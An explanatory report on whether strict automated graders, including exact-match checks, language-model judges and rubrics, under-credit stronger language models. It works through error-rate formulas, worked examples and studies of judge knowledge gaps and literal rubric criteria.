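# Whether strict automated graders under-credit stronger language models, and how to detect it

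## How automated graders work, and what the claim says

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automated grader is any program that marks the models' answers without a human. It may be a few lines of code that compare two pieces of text, or a second language model, called a judge.

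A strict grader gives credit only to answers that closely match the official one, and gives none in doubtful cases. The worry is that this may penalize better models more than worse ones. An able model may lose points because it adds an exception that the official answer lacks, solves a task in a way nobody foresaw, or gives an answer that the grader cannot check. If so, published scores understate the best models, and increasingly so as models improve.

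Humans mark few benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Judges were used in 17.1% and human raters in 13.0%. Judges now do more of the marking, at least in prominent rankings. The current index from the testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations. Those that use a judge for some or all of the marking make up 60% of the total weight, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Test suites and other programmatic checks account for nearly all the rest.

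### Three kinds of grader

An invented example shows how the kinds differ. A medical benchmark asks which drug a doctor should try first for some illness. Its rubric, the list of criteria with the points each one earns, has a single line, "drug X is the first choice". The same sentence is the reference answer, the official answer that a grader compares all others to. A model replies, "Drug X is the first choice except in kidney failure". In this example the exception is medically right, so a specialist would mark the reply correct and might well prefer it to the reference answer. The reply is a qualified answer, one that adds conditions, exceptions or degrees of confidence to its main claim.

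Fixed checks in code are the oldest kind of grader. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with several, and UK AISI's *Scorers* sets out what each one does with an answer. They disagree about the drug reply:

- The exact check requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer, so it marks the reply incorrect.
- The substring check looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply, finds it, and marks the reply correct.
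- The position check looks by default at the end of the reply. There it finds "kidney failure", and marks the reply incorrect. Set to look at the beginning, it gives credit.
- The F1 check scores the overlap of words. By a plain count, all six words of the reference answer appear in the reply but make up only six of its ten words, which gives a score of 0.75.

These checks match text without assessing the medical content. Both the substring check and the default position check, which failed the better answer, would pass the reply "It is a myth that drug X is the first choice". If a benchmark designer writes a pattern that extracts only the drug's name, the qualified reply passes, but so does any reply that names X in the right place and adds something false about it.

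For programming tasks, the fixed check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. The wording of the answer doesn't matter, but the tests still depend on what someone expected the code to do. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic to testing models that act over many steps, describes code-based graders as fast, inexpensive and reproducible. The main weakness it lists is that they are "brittle to valid variations".

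Language-model judges given a reference answer or rubric are meant to avoid the brittleness of text matching. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a version in which the software puts the question, the criterion and the reply into one prompt, which instructs a language model to reason about them and end with C for correct or I for incorrect. The software then uses a fixed pattern to extract the last grade. Unlike a text match, the judge can treat "X should come first unless the kidneys have failed" as equivalent to the original reply.

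The judge's treatment of the exception is less predictable. One judge might give the point because the reply contains the required fact and something more. Another might withhold it because the rubric recommends X without conditions and the reply adds one. Both readings are defensible, and which one a judge adopts depends on its instructions. Inspect has an option for partial credit, worth half a point by default. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, the judge must fail a criterion if any required element is "missing, materially wrong, unsupported, or not evidenced", and may not award part of a point. Under such instructions, a reply may fail for mentioning kidneys just because the rubric line was written without considering them. The verdict can also change between runs because judges usually run with some randomness, and UK AISI warns that borderline grades shift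 for this reason.

Judges with neither a reference answer nor a question-specific rubric have only the question, the reply and a general standard, such as "is this accurate and helpful?". The grade for the drug reply then depends on what the judge has learned about drug X. A judge that learned the exception in training will probably reward it, while one that didn't may mark it as an error, or accept it because it sounds like something a careful doctor would say. Some of these judges compare two replies and pick the better one. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* covers those that score a single reply, which evaluators need when there is no second reply to compare or when a simple preference is too coarse. Without a reference answer, there is no official wording for a model to depart from. The usual error is to over-credit wrong answers, a tendency Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) note in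 *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*.

### Two error rates

A grader can make two kinds of error, which have to be measured separately. The false rejection rate is the share of a model's correct answers that the grader marks wrong, as the exact match did with the drug reply. The false acceptance rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the grader marks correct, as the substring match did with the "myth" reply.

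Feng and colleagues measured how often graders reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, using short answers to general-knowledge questions that human annotators had labelled. In a pilot with 141 answers, exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Looking for the reference answer anywhere in the reply cut the false rejections to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. On a later, larger set, a judge that saw the reference answers and gave a yes-or-no verdict withheld about 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved and gave wrong answers about 3% of the credit they did not deserve. For a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, these figures were about 15% and 40%, so the two error rates can differ widely within a single grader. The sample was balanced by official label, which makes the figures useful for comparing graders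 but a poor guide to typical rates.

Grading errors also compound when an answer must meet every criterion to count. Artificial Analysis runs a test called GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and its headline score counts only attempts that satisfy every criterion. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an answer meets, independently of one another, a flawless answer to a task with 13 criteria passes with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 13, or about 51%. The judge would then reject nearly half of the flawless answers to such tasks, even if it were not biased against any model.

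### What an even-handed grader does to scores

A model's true score is the share of its answers that are correct, and its recorded score is the share that the grader marks correct. The recorded score contains the correct answers that survive marking and the wrong answers that slip through:

recorded score = true score × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true score) × false acceptance rate

The formula is an old one from medical screening, where tests for a disease make the same two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. For example, a grader with both error rates at 5% for every model might mark 100 answers from a weak model and 100 from a strong one.

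| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 30% | 90% |
| Correct answers rejected | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded score | 32% | 86% |
| Share of rejected answers that are in fact correct | 2% | 32% |

The weaker model gains two points and the stronger one loses four, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 54. A perfect model would score 95%. The grader treats both models alike, but the stronger model has more correct answers that can be marked wrong and fewer wrong answers that can be marked right.

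The gap between two models' recorded scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (here 0.9). As long as the error rates add up to less than 1, that multiplier is positive and the models stay in their true order, but closer together. The true score above which a grader understates rather than overstates a model's performance depends on the relative size of the two error rates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates every true score below 75% and understates every one above it.

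Anyone who alleges unfairness has to compare the grader with this baseline. The last row of the table shows that even an unbiased grader can produce what looks like strong evidence of bias against the strong model. About a third of the strong model's 14 rejected answers are correct, compared with only one or two of the weak model's 68.

The alleged bias, which this report calls a grader-capability mismatch, is a false rejection rate that rises with the ability of the model being graded. If the rate in the example stayed at 5% for the weaker model but rose to 15% for the stronger one, the stronger model's recorded score would fall from 86% to 77%, and the gap between the models would shrink to 45 points. The mismatch causes this nine-point drop, but the recorded scores alone are not enough to distinguish it from the four points the model would have lost anyway.

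### Four parts of the claim

The claim that strict graders under-credit stronger models combines four statements: graders reject correct answers, they reject a larger share of a stronger model's correct answers, they do so because those answers contain qualifications, and model rankings change as a result. Each statement can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

The easy part of the claim to establish is that graders reject correct answers. This requires only a set of answers, from any model, with trustworthy human labels. The results of Feng and colleagues establish it for short factual questions.

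To show that false rejections fall more heavily on stronger models, researchers have to measure the false rejection rate separately for each model, because a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whose answers it is marking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two small models' answers to exam questions and computed the multiplier described above, 1 minus the two error rates, for each pairing. In biology, the multiplier was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other under the first judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 under the second. In mathematics, the differences were small enough to be chance. The multiplier combines both error rates, so these results don't isolate false rejections, and two models of modest ability cannot reveal a trend with ability. Careless set-up can also produce differences between models. In Inspect, if the user names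 no judge, the model under test marks its own answers, so every model in the comparison faces a different grader.

Developers most often report a judge's agreement with human experts, but this figure is a poor substitute for the error rates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the same agreement rate is compatible with bias in either direction. For example, the strong model in the table has a true accuracy of 90%. With both error rates at 5%, the grader agrees with the truth on 95% of the model's answers and records a score of 86%. A grader that accepted all of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones would also agree with the truth on 95%, but would record a score of 95%.

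Falling agreement between automated graders and human experts on stronger models is therefore weak evidence that the graders under-credit them. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, the automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human professional's, so part of the decline occurs because good work is hard to rank, even for people. The grader, itself built on an OpenAI model, also matched the experts less well on OpenAI's capable models. *GDPval* attributes this to models often favouring their own responses, which would make the grader too generous to those models.

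Proving a mismatch doesn't show what causes it. Stronger models answer more hard questions correctly, and hard questions may have worse reference answers. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and its grader rejects 2% of correct answers to the easy ones and 20% of correct answers to the hard ones, whichever model wrote them. A weak model that solves 28 easy questions and 2 hard ones has a false rejection rate of about 3%. A strong model that solves all the easy questions and 40 hard ones has a rate of 10%. This is a mismatch by definition, but qualification didn't cause it. To show that qualification causes a mismatch, an experimenter would have to change only the qualification in an answer, for instance by submitting the drug reply with and without its exception, and also show that stronger models write more qualified answers. A judge may fail a correct answer because it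 applies the rubric literally or because it lacks the knowledge to check the answer, among other possible reasons.

Whether rankings change then depends on how much the grader's errors differ between models, compared with the gaps between their scores. A grader that treats all models alike keeps them in order. Dorner and colleagues show that errors that vary from model to model can change the order, but a model leading by ten points stays first if those errors lower its score by two points relative to the others.

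## Judges that know less than the model they grade

A judge can fail a correct answer because the judge has the facts wrong. If it learned in training that drug Y is the first choice, and has no reference answer to correct it, it will probably reject even the plain, correct reply "Drug X". This will happen more often the more a model knows that the judge doesn't, so a gap in knowledge could produce a grader-capability mismatch even if no model ever qualified an answer.

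### How a judge marks without a reference answer

To test judges in this position, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models, from very small ones up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, solve 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Each model then judged samples of all the models' solutions without seeing the official answers. The researchers used those answers to count how often the judges rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones.

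In their case studies, the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the result with the solution they were grading. When the judge's own solution is wrong, a correct one looks like a mistake. As the problems got harder, the judges recognised fewer of the correct solutions, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Another language model checked the judges' reasoning and found errors in the judge's own working in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, which leaves more than half to other causes.

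### Using the judge's own answers as the key

One way to isolate the effect of a judge's ignorance is to mark every model against the judge's own answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each developer or model architecture, the researchers took the most accurate model as the "judge" and used its answers as the answer key. The "judge" never read or assessed any text, so the experiment shows what would happen if a judge marked purely by comparison with its own answers.

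Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The difference has two parts:

recorded score − true score = share of questions where both choose the same wrong option − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

The first part consists of false acceptances, and its size depends on how often models make the same mistakes. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one time in three if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. The second part consists of false rejections, and a model that has overtaken the judge is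 bound to have some.

Dorner and colleagues prove that using a weaker judge's answers as the key can exactly reverse the ranking of the models it grades (Proposition 1). This happens when every question has two options and every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly. Two stronger models answer the same 70 correctly, plus 10 and 20 more, for totals of 80 and 90. The table also includes a weaker model that answers 50 correctly, all of them among the judge's 70.

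| | Weaker model | Strong model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Recorded score | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 12.5% | 22% |

When a question has only two options, a model and a judge that both get it wrong must have chosen the same answer. A model that gets right everything the judge does, and more, therefore agrees with the judge on the 70 questions the judge gets right and on every question the model gets wrong. Its recorded score is 70 plus its number of mistakes, so each mistake it corrects lowers its score by one point. The strongest model gets the same score as one that knows little more than half as much.

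This fits the exact definition of a grader-capability mismatch, since the false rejection rate rises from 0% to 22% and no answer contains a qualification. The reversal also depends on false acceptances. If the judge rejected every wrong answer, the two stronger models would tie at 70. The reversal can also occur with four options instead of two. With the 60% overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, the two stronger models would score 82 and 76, still in the wrong order.

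The key assumption is that the stronger models know everything the judge knows. If the judge's 30 mistakes were instead random with respect to what the other models know, it would reject 30% of every model's correct answers and accept 30% of its wrong ones. The models with true scores of 80 and 90 would then score 62 and 66, much lower but still in the right order. Dorner and colleagues defend their assumption with earlier research on classifiers, which found that when the worse of two classifiers is right, the better one usually is too.

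The leaderboard results also look more like overlapping knowledge than random mistakes. Suppose a judge with 70% accuracy made its mistakes at random, and gave the same answer as another model in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. It would overstate only true scores below 37.5%. The judges in Kim and colleagues' data tended to overstate the scores of models up to their own level. But real models' knowledge doesn't overlap perfectly. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in the exam benchmark MMLU, to mark the ten best models on HELM in July 2024. The resulting ranking was heavily scrambled but not fully reversed.

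### Judges that read the answer

In practice, a judge usually reads an explanation along with the chosen option. A good explanation may lead it to accept a correct answer it would not have reached alone, but a bad explanation that is fluent may also lead it to accept a wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges in the more realistic setting where they have no reference answer. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult multiple-choice exam questions with the options removed. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model of its own family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge put the two in the wrong order.

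Both recorded scores are far above the multiple-choice scores, which suggests that the judge's main error was passing wrong answers, and that it passed more of them when they came from the model related to it. Across all nine judges, a model's recorded score rose with its similarity to the judge, measured by how often the two gave the same answers, including the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. After controls for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Accuracy also raised scores under every judge, so stronger models usually gained from being right, but they gained less if their answers were unlike the judge's.

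Zhou and colleagues measured the two error rates separately, and their results fit poorly with the claim that judges under-credit strong models. The judges accepted most correct solutions, usually more than 70%, and the share rose slightly when stronger models wrote them. But the judges got worse at detecting errors as the models they graded got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' mistakes included more contradictions and other surface errors, while strong models made mistakes early and then reasoned consistently from them.

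To compare the models fairly, the researchers measured acceptance only on problems that every model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. This leaves out the problems that only strong models can solve, which a judge is also most likely to get wrong. On a given question, a stronger model's correct answer seems at least as likely to pass as a weaker model's. But over a whole benchmark, the false rejection rate could still rise with ability because the stronger model answers more hard questions correctly, as in the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard ones. Whether it does depends on how many questions are too hard for the judge.

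### Answering a question and judging it

If judges misgrade answers because they lack knowledge, they should grade more accurately on questions they can answer themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 questions that finance professionals wrote, with full solutions, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Three human experts graded each of 1,200 answers from six models, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

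The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it marked one answer at a time. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
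| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly, and much better on the others. The fifth, Yi, did poorly on both. The margins of error are wide (GPT-4o's kappa was 0.16, plus or minus 0.14), but all five judges did worse on the questions they had answered wrongly. Kappa, like other measures of agreement, doesn't measure whether judges that don't know the answer grade too harshly or too leniently.

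Another experiment suggests that such judges are more often lenient. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges mark answers by three other models on 21 tasks. The results at first look like those of Krumdick and colleagues. The F1 score here measures how well a judge's "correct" verdicts matched the answers that were actually correct. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on those it could not.

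Much of that difference came from the answers being marked. On average, each judge passed between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were actually correct. This leniency does much more harm on questions where most answers are wrong than on those where most are right. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation between answering a question and judging it was weak. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

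Lin and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the judge had the question wrong and the other model had it right, which is where a knowledge gap should cause false rejections. Judges graded these answers more accurately than wrong answers, because a judge that tends to say "correct" will usually be right about a correct answer. This is good evidence that judges don't routinely reject answers they couldn't have produced themselves. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, since Lin and colleagues deliberately chose judges that were mostly stronger than the models they graded.

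Instructions can strengthen the link. When the researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. The judge then behaves more like the answer key in Kim and colleagues' experiment. On MMLU-Pro, this method improved marking only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge may penalise a correct answer for not matching its own mistaken one. Telling a judge to withhold credit when in doubt probably carries the same risk, because it removes the leniency that now earns credit for many correct answers the judge can't confirm.

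### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Some developers train a model specifically to grade, using answers with known verdicts. Those answers come from the models available at the time, but the judge may later grade answers from newer, better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with Olympiad-style mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then used three methods to train three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on the weak group's answers.

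Each test gave the judge one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one regardless of order. All nine trained judges were less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The two tests used the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the drop. Training on the strong group's answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine judges then graded the strong group more accurately than the weak one. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the drops were smaller, at most 1.8 points.

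Something other than out-of-date training may have caused the loss. Before any training as judges, the same three models also did worse on the strong group's mathematics answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was about 3.5 points both before training and after training on the weak group's answers. Stronger models' answers seem to be harder for these judges to mark even before training, and training on such answers removes the difficulty.

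The experiment can't show whether strong models lose credit. A judge may pick the wrong answer from a pair because the correct one looks worse than it should or because the incorrect one looks better than it should, and Zhou and colleagues' results make the second explanation more likely. Since both answers in a pair come from the same model, the test never compares a strong model's answer with a weak one's. The judges are also small, and even the "strong" models solved no more than half of the problems.

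### What a correct reference answer repairs

The most direct remedy is to give the judge the knowledge it lacks. In the table from Krumdick and colleagues' study, an expert's solution raises every judge's agreement with the experts, with the largest gains on questions the judge could not answer. On those questions, GPT-4o's agreement rises from 0.16 to 0.81. Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's solution also agrees with the experts more than GPT-4o does without one, so access to the right answer can matter more than the judge's ability.

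The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa averaged over the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own solution, which the experts had confirmed, and 0.69 with an expert's solution. When the researchers introduced an error into the experts' solutions, average kappa fell to 0.21, and the judges rejected many more correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. If an older model wrote the reference and nobody checked it, a judge may reject a newer model's correct answer because it disagrees with an error in the reference.

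Judges also don't always follow the reference they receive. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for short factual questions with false ones and instructed 13 judges to grade by them. With randomly chosen replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, because judges often rejected answers that conflicted with what they had learned. Larger judges were not consistently better, but GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset.

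A judge that overrides a true reference is more worrying than one that overrides a false reference, but the same experiments are reassuring on this point. On questions where a judge's own answer differed from the official one, it graded about as accurately when the reference was the official answer as when it was the judge's own answer. Judges seem to resist a reference mainly when it is implausible, and a true answer that they failed to find is usually plausible enough for them to accept.

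How much a reference helps also depends on how many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test on 500 pairs in which a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain arose because correct answers in this test simply repeated the reference. A summary, by contrast, can be accurate in many ways, and a reference summary shows only one. When the judge checked summaries for errors, a reference led it to wrongly flag more sentences, although the increase was statistically clear under only one of two scoring methods.

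## How literal rubrics reject qualified answers

A correct reference answer gives a judge information it lacks, but, like a rubric, it also gives the judge something to match. People usually write a rubric criterion with one expected answer in mind, so a judge that applies it literally may reject a correct reply that adds to that answer or words it differently.

### From one expected answer to a rejection

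The problem starts when the criterion is written. An expert who writes "drug X is the first choice" probably has an ordinary patient in mind but doesn't say so. A criterion can also include irrelevant details. If the expert's own answer was to start drug X and repeat a blood test after two weeks, the rubric might require a test after two weeks, and a reply that sensibly suggests three would fail.

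Language models that write rubrics make the same mistake. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to draft and revise rubrics. In one experiment, a model compared replies with an expert's reference answer, and the flaws it found became new criteria. These tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, and *Rubricon* warns that such criteria may penalise valid alternatives just for being different. It doesn't report how often this happened, and the finished system leaves the step out.

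Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *QUBRIC*, which presents a method for training models on rubric scores. Three criteria for a programming question required a particular way of setting up a web form. All four sampled replies used another valid way, so they failed all three.

A judge that takes "the first choice" in the criterion to mean "for most patients" will pass the reply with the kidney exception, while one that takes it to mean "for every patient" will fail it. The question might show which reading is right, but some judges never see it. *Rubricon* gives the judge only the reply and a single criterion, on the assumption that each criterion is self-contained.

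Correct replies can depart from the criterion in other ways. "Start with X and switch to Y only if side effects appear" implies that X is the first choice without stating it. If the rubric also requires that the reply "cites the trial that compared X with Y", a reply that reaches X by ruling out the alternatives loses a point even though it names the right drug.

How the judge handles doubtful cases then depends on its instructions. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers about Korean fire-safety law with a short, strict prompt. An answer earns 1 if it is "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. The prompt doesn't tell the judge to be conservative, but a judge that is unsure about an answer can easily give it 0. The prompt in *QUBRIC* is more tolerant: "Score CONCEPTS, not exact terms." A judge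 with that instruction would probably accept "start with X", although the same prompt forbids credit for ideas that the judge has to fill in itself.

Strict grading penalizes qualified answers most because judges rate them as less likely to meet the criterion. Suppose a judge gives the plain reply "Drug X" a 95% chance of meeting the criterion and the reply with the exception a 60% chance. Both pass if the judge accepts any reply that is more likely right than wrong, but only the plain one passes if the threshold is 80%.

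Rejecting qualified answers produces a grader-capability mismatch only if stronger models qualify their answers more often. Suppose a judge rejects 2% of plain correct answers and 30% of qualified ones. A weaker model that qualifies 10% of its correct answers has a false rejection rate of 4.8%, while a stronger model that qualifies 40% has a rate of 13.2%. If both models qualified their correct answers equally often, their rates would be the same, however harsh the judge.

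### How far judges mark below people

Chae and colleagues measured both error rates for a strict judge. They took questions from a public petition portal and used the replies from Korea's National Fire Agency as reference answers. Two of the researchers re-marked GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the relevant law, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). The judge had wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all answers) and wrongly accepted 3% of the incorrect ones (0.9% of all answers). GPT-4o scored 72% by the researchers' marking and 62% by the judge's.

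If the judge made errors at these rates for every model, it would take about 2 points off a true score of 30% and 13 points off one of 90%. This is the even-handed shrinkage described earlier, though unusually lopsided. Chae and colleagues audited only GPT-4o's answers, so it is unknown whether there is also a mismatch. GPT-4o was also the judge, so any tendency to favour its own answers would have made it more lenient here than with other models.

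The study is less clear about why the judge rejected correct answers. Chae and colleagues write in one place that the judge may reject answers that are consistent with the facts but not specific enough, and in another that it mostly penalised answers with more detail than a brief official one. In their printed example, someone asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp may count as a place with outside airflow, which is exempt, and that the asker should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. The judge rejected this answer, but the researchers accepted it.

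In this example, the official answer contained the qualification and the rejected answer did not. A grader could also reasonably object that a list of eight exemptions doesn't tell the asker which one applies to a ramp. The audit is good evidence that the judge was too strict, but weak evidence that qualifications were the reason.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same tendency in a much broader comparison. It tested several judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from nine human-labelled datasets. The main judges were fast, low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On six of the seven datasets that used graded levels rather than pass or fail, every language-model judge scored the work lower, on average, than human raters did. Raising the reasoning effort or using higher-priced models from the same companies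 didn't change that.

The gap was widest for essays by learners of English. Of the human labels, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels, while no language-model judge gave more than 4.2% of its marks at those levels. Part of this gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the human labels were averages halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, which raised the labels by about a quarter of a level on average.

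The study lists literal reading as one possible cause. The others are a reluctance to award top levels, habits shared through training, disagreement among the raters, and conventions the raters followed that weren't stated in the criteria. Its data can't separate these causes, but one result suggests that the wording of the criteria isn't the whole explanation. The study also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, received the same criteria and, in one of its modes, exactly matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, close to the 51.4% rate at which the raters matched one another.

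A well-chosen model judge can apply most criteria about as people do. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, each marked by two to five people. When they replaced one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt, agreement among the raters held steady or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. This result is optimistic because they picked the best of 523 prompt configurations across 15 models.

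### Rubrics written by people and by models

Wrong rejections come partly from the rubric rather than the judge. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each task without seeing the replies, which kept them from building the criteria around one answer. Seven judges then chose between the replies, once with their own rubrics and once with the annotators'.

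Human-written rubrics raised every judge's accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 54.6% to 82.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 57.8% to 84.9%. Random guessing would score 50%. More capable judges gained about as much as GPT-4o-mini, so being able to apply a rubric doesn't seem to make a model able to write one.

The model-written rubrics contained more of the criteria that can lead a literal grader to reject good answers. The researchers scored each criterion for how rigid it was and how necessary it was to the task, and 13.7% of the model-written criteria were rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. In a separate comparison of five ways of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric for the same task. Some of these may be sensible checks that the annotators left out, but a judge that enforces all of them can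 fail a good reply on many more criteria.

These figures describe hard cases. The researchers deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so the gap on ordinary replies may be smaller. The study also measures how often a judge picks the better of two replies, so its results can't be converted into a false rejection rate.

Rubrics written by experts may also be too strict. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has rubrics written by physicians and, for many questions, answers written by human experts. Tkachenko and colleagues found that these answers don't score highly under the rubrics. Either the experts left out things that matter, or the rubrics require more than a good answer needs.

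### Whether stronger models lose more

Most of this research can't show whether strict graders under-credit stronger models, because it doesn't separate results by model ability. Chae and colleagues audited only one model, *RubricBench* doesn't sort its replies by author, and Baumartz and colleagues graded students. Rao and Callison-Burch used a mix of human and machine text and didn't break down the results by model strength.

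*Rubricon* does use model strength. For each criterion, the system computes a "strong–weak edge":

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's replies − pass rate of the weaker model's replies

Suppose a strong model recommends drug X in all five of its replies, but a literal judge fails three of them for adding a kidney exception. The strong model's pass rate is 40%. A weak model recommends X without exceptions in all three of its replies, so its pass rate is 100%. The criterion's edge, which is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's, is −0.6. *Rubricon* deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.1, and any that a language model classifies as one a weak or evasive reply could meet.

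In the first round, this pruning removed 8% to 20% of the criteria, depending on the benchmark. The rubrics' rankings of replies then agreed slightly more with those of expert rubrics, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.395 to 0.408. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report how many criteria were deleted for having a negative edge, which would have given a rough count of those that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones.

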